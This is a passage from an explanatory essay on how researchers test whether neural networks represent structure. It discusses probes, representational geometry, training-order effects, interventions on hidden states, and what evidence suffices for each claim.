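*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with a philosophical tradition in which to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, a successful probe is direct evidence of representation.

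The usual objection is that information is too common. Yetman notes that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to navigate. Researchers also interpret a good probe score in different ways. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists interpretations based on the quality of the hidden states, the readability of the information and the ease of extracting it.

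A probe may find a different property from the one its makers wanted. Yetman describes how Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate, but they did much worse on negated versions of the statements, and some fell below chance. They had probably found a property that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

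Yetman replies that information about a correlated property is still information. He adds that simple probes show more than complicated ones, because if a small linear probe can extract something, the later layers of a large model should be able to as well. This is a good reason to think that the model *could* use the information, but it does not show that the model does.

### One function, two geometries

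Reading a structure from distances raises a further problem, because the same function can go with very different distances. Suppose that a network has to give each room's position in the corridor, from 0 for coffee to 3 for age. Its input is the position in binary, written as two digits a and b, so the right output is 2a + b. The network has two layers that only multiply and add. Here are two networks that do the job:

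Network A: hidden state (2a, b); output = 1 × 2a + 1 × b

Network B: hidden state (a, 3b); output = 2 × a + ⅓ × 3b

| Room | Input | Hidden state in A | Hidden state in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| epoch | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 1 |
| tea | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| age | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 |

Networks A and B give the same output for every possible input, but "coffee" is closest to "epoch" in A and to "tea" in B. The distance correlation with the corridor is 0.62 for A and −0.28 for B.

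Two networks can just as easily have the same geometry and behave differently. If network A keeps its hidden states but its second layer uses the weights ½ and 2, the output becomes a + 2b. This swaps epoch and tea, which gives a different corridor.

*Not all solutions are created equal* works out how far this freedom goes. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and Q is any matrix that has an inverse, then:

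(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁

The first layer can reshape the hidden states with Q as long as the second layer undoes the change. The researchers used this kind of freedom to arrange one network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant without changing its outputs on the training data. They also drew two elephants in the hidden states of a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, without changing the label it gave to any training image.

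The geometry is no longer arbitrary if the sum of squared weights is as low as possible. The hidden states of all such solutions differ only by rotation or reflection, so the similarities among them are the same. In the corridor example, the sum is 7 for network A, about 14 for B and about 4.5 at the minimum. Solutions at the minimum put the four rooms on a straight line, in order and evenly spaced, so their distance correlation is 1.

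The solutions that best tolerate small random errors in the weights also have a unique set of similarities, though not always the same one. But neither tolerating noise in the inputs nor performing well on new data determines the geometry, so good scores on held-out items do not guarantee that a network's distances reflect its task.

Training often favours small weights, so real networks may be closer to the orderly solution than to the elephants. However, the proofs cover only two-layer linear networks and do not show which solution training will reach.

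### Traces of training order

Networks can also end up with different geometry because they learned things in a different order. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with the same weights, but one learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, while the other learned 5–9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

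In 16 pairs, both networks scored at least 97% and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Mutlu used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare their hidden states. Like representational similarity analysis, CKA compares the similarities among items in one network with those in another. A CKA of 1 is a perfect match.

history score = 1 − average CKA over two layers

The matched pairs had an average history score of 0.139. Longer shared training did not remove the difference. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000, although five pairs are too few to show a real increase.

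The paired networks matched in accuracy but disagreed on about 3.1% of images, so they did not compute the same function. After all 20 pairs had finished 10,000 shared updates, each network was wrong on about 1.5% of images and the two networks in a pair disagreed on 2.7%, so they probably made most of their mistakes on different images. Some of the difference in geometry may therefore reflect differences in behaviour that accuracy does not measure.

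Both histories left nearly the same information about the digits in the hidden states. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on those states, using 500 labelled images per digit, their average accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points. It would help to compare these pairs with networks that learned the digits in the same order but saw differently shuffled images. That would show how much of the history score comes from task order rather than from any small change early in training.

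### Simple features take up more room

Even within one network, the most visible structure may not be the most important. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment that three of the team first reported in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. A network received 32 binary inputs and had to answer two yes-or-no questions. The easy one was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

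The network answered both questions perfectly on held-out inputs. But in its last hidden layer, the easy answer accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard answer for about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that matched the easy answer, with almost no sign of the hard one.

The researchers then added vectors to the hidden states. Adding a vector in one direction flipped only the easy answers, and adding one in another direction flipped only the hard ones. The hard answers flipped after a much smaller change. The network therefore depended on both features, even though one accounted for roughly ten times as much of the variance.

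Comparing networks by their geometry gave similarly misleading results. A network trained on both questions looked much like one trained only on the easy question and very unlike one trained only on the hard question. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that the network trained on both had never learned the hard question.

The imbalance arises partly because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, which spread the variance over different directions. To check whether exactly one of two inputs is on, for example, it can check that at least one is on but not both, or it can look separately for each input being on alone. The bias does not always favour simple features, though. In some image-recognition networks, shape accounted for more of the variance than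 colour, although the networks learned colour faster.

Park and colleagues' experiment with the days of the week may be a similar case, because the first two principal components showed the usual order of the days while the model was following the new ring. Low variance is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a structure.

A probe's failure to find information is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot decrypt. The computer can add two encrypted salaries and return an encrypted total, but a simple probe of the intermediate steps would not find the salaries. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why real networks tend to use more readable formats.

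### Changing the structure to see what happens

Many philosophers think a representation must have an effect. Yetman cites Rosa Cao's view that changing a representation should change later behaviour in ways that make sense given what it represents. Lampinen and colleagues similarly require that researchers can reliably read the information and that changing it has the expected effect.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains why a state's causes alone don't settle what it represents. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, a horse in poor light may also cause it. These causes don't determine whether the state represents a dog, and so misrepresents the horse, or represents something like "dog or badly lit horse". Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to the state's function, which depends partly on how later parts of the system use it.

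A later study of the Othello model, which Yetman also describes, meets this standard unusually well. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe could classify each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then changed the hidden states to flip a square from "yours" to "mine", and the model's predicted moves became consistent with the altered board. In effect, they made the model misrepresent the board, and Jacqueline Harding (2023) argues that a state counts as a representation only if it could misrepresent something in this way.

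The effect of an intervention also depends on the stage of the game. Late in a game, the model often computed its next move before it computed the state of the board. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so it could choose a move without using the board state. Changing the model's representation of the board at that stage might therefore have no effect, even though the same representation mattered earlier in the game.

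An intervention can also miss a cause because another one takes over. If lightning and a grease fire both set a house alight, preventing only one of them would not save it. Yetman replies that researchers can rerun a model on the same input, removing a different possible cause each time. They should also remove the causes together, because removing only a structure that has a backup can have as little effect as removing one that plays no role.

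An intervention can also remove more than intended, so Harding suggests checking that probes for other properties still work afterwards. This would be a useful check on Ransome's erasure of the grid layout, which may also have made it harder for the model to identify the current word. If a probe could still identify the word after the erasure, that would be a less likely explanation for the erasure's effect.

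Lampinen and colleagues argue that even a perfect intervention can be biased, because researchers usually intervene on structures they have already found with tools such as principal component analysis, which have their own biases. A large change to one structure can also overwhelm the contribution of others. Park and colleagues moved words along the first two or three components, so their results are evidence that those components matter but don't rule out a role for the rest.

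### Using the structure for another task

Harding defines representation relative to a task, which suits experiments because researchers always examine hidden states while a system is performing a particular task. Yetman thinks this gives up too much explanatory power. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

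Lepori and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models when they ask whether a model can flexibly use a layout it learned from a prompt. Conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning depends on the part it plays in inferences, also supports a demanding standard. On this view, a layout that serves only one kind of prediction gives its words very little meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Piantadosi and Hill have applied conceptual role semantics to language models.

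But requiring transfer can lead testers to reject structures that a system really uses. Someone who can follow a route on a map but has never learned to estimate distances from it still has a map. Likewise, a model might have a layout and lack only the steps needed to apply it to a new question. Testers can partly reduce this problem by first teaching the model the new task with other materials, as Matsutani and colleagues did with demonstrations from other grids.

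Success on the new task is also ambiguous, because many of the models in that study improved mainly by elimination, which does not require a layout. To show that both tasks use the same structure, researchers would have to alter the same directions in both tasks and get the changes in answers expected from that structure.

### Matching the evidence to the question

The right combination of evidence depends on what the tester needs to know:

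| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Will the model handle new items of this kind? | Held-out tests across the conditions in which people will use it | Hidden states that form an orderly map |
| Where in the model can this information be read? | Probes at several layers, with control tasks | Correct answers |
| Does the model use this structure to answer? | Interventions that shift answers as the structure predicts and leave other information intact | A successful probe, or a fall in accuracy alone |
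| Do two models work in the same way? | The same interventions on both models | Equal accuracy or similar geometry |
| Does the model have a map it can reuse? | Success on a new task, and interventions on the same structure in both tasks | Success on either task alone |

A company that only wants to know whether a model will sort next month's customer emails correctly can concentrate on held-out tests, without examining the model's hidden states. A researcher needs much more evidence to claim that a model navigates with an internal map.

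Gathering the extra evidence can take many interventions. He et al. tested claims about which attention heads were enough to carry an answer in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a set of heads no larger than a given size was enough, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. Showing that no smaller set was enough took more work. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

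Small experiments can often give the wrong answer. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts and took the result at face value, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still did so 16% of the time. The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the success rate's distance from the threshold, so halving that distance requires about four times as many interventions.

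Requiring all four standards would also rule out the strongest claims about many models, because only the companies that own closed models can intervene on their hidden states. And it would reject some models that had learned the structure. Suppose such a model had an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests' errors were independent. Its chance of passing all four would be only 0.8⁴, or 41%. Yetman argues that meeting all of his own conditions for representation, which combine information, the ability to use it, robust behaviour and a causal role, is sufficient, but he does not claim that it is necessary.
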